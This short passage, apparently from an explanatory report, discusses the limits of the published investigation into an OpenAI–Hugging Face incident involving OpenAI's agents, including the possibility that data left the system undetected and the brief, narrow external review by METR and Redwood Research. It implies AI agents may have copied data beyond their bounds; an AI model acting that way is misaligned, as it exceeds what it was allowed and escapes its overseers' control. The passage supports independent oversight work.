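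A published investigation covers only the evidence its investigators examined. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the system. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents from outside the company, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says METR's review was to be brief and limited to specific questions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or check full investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.
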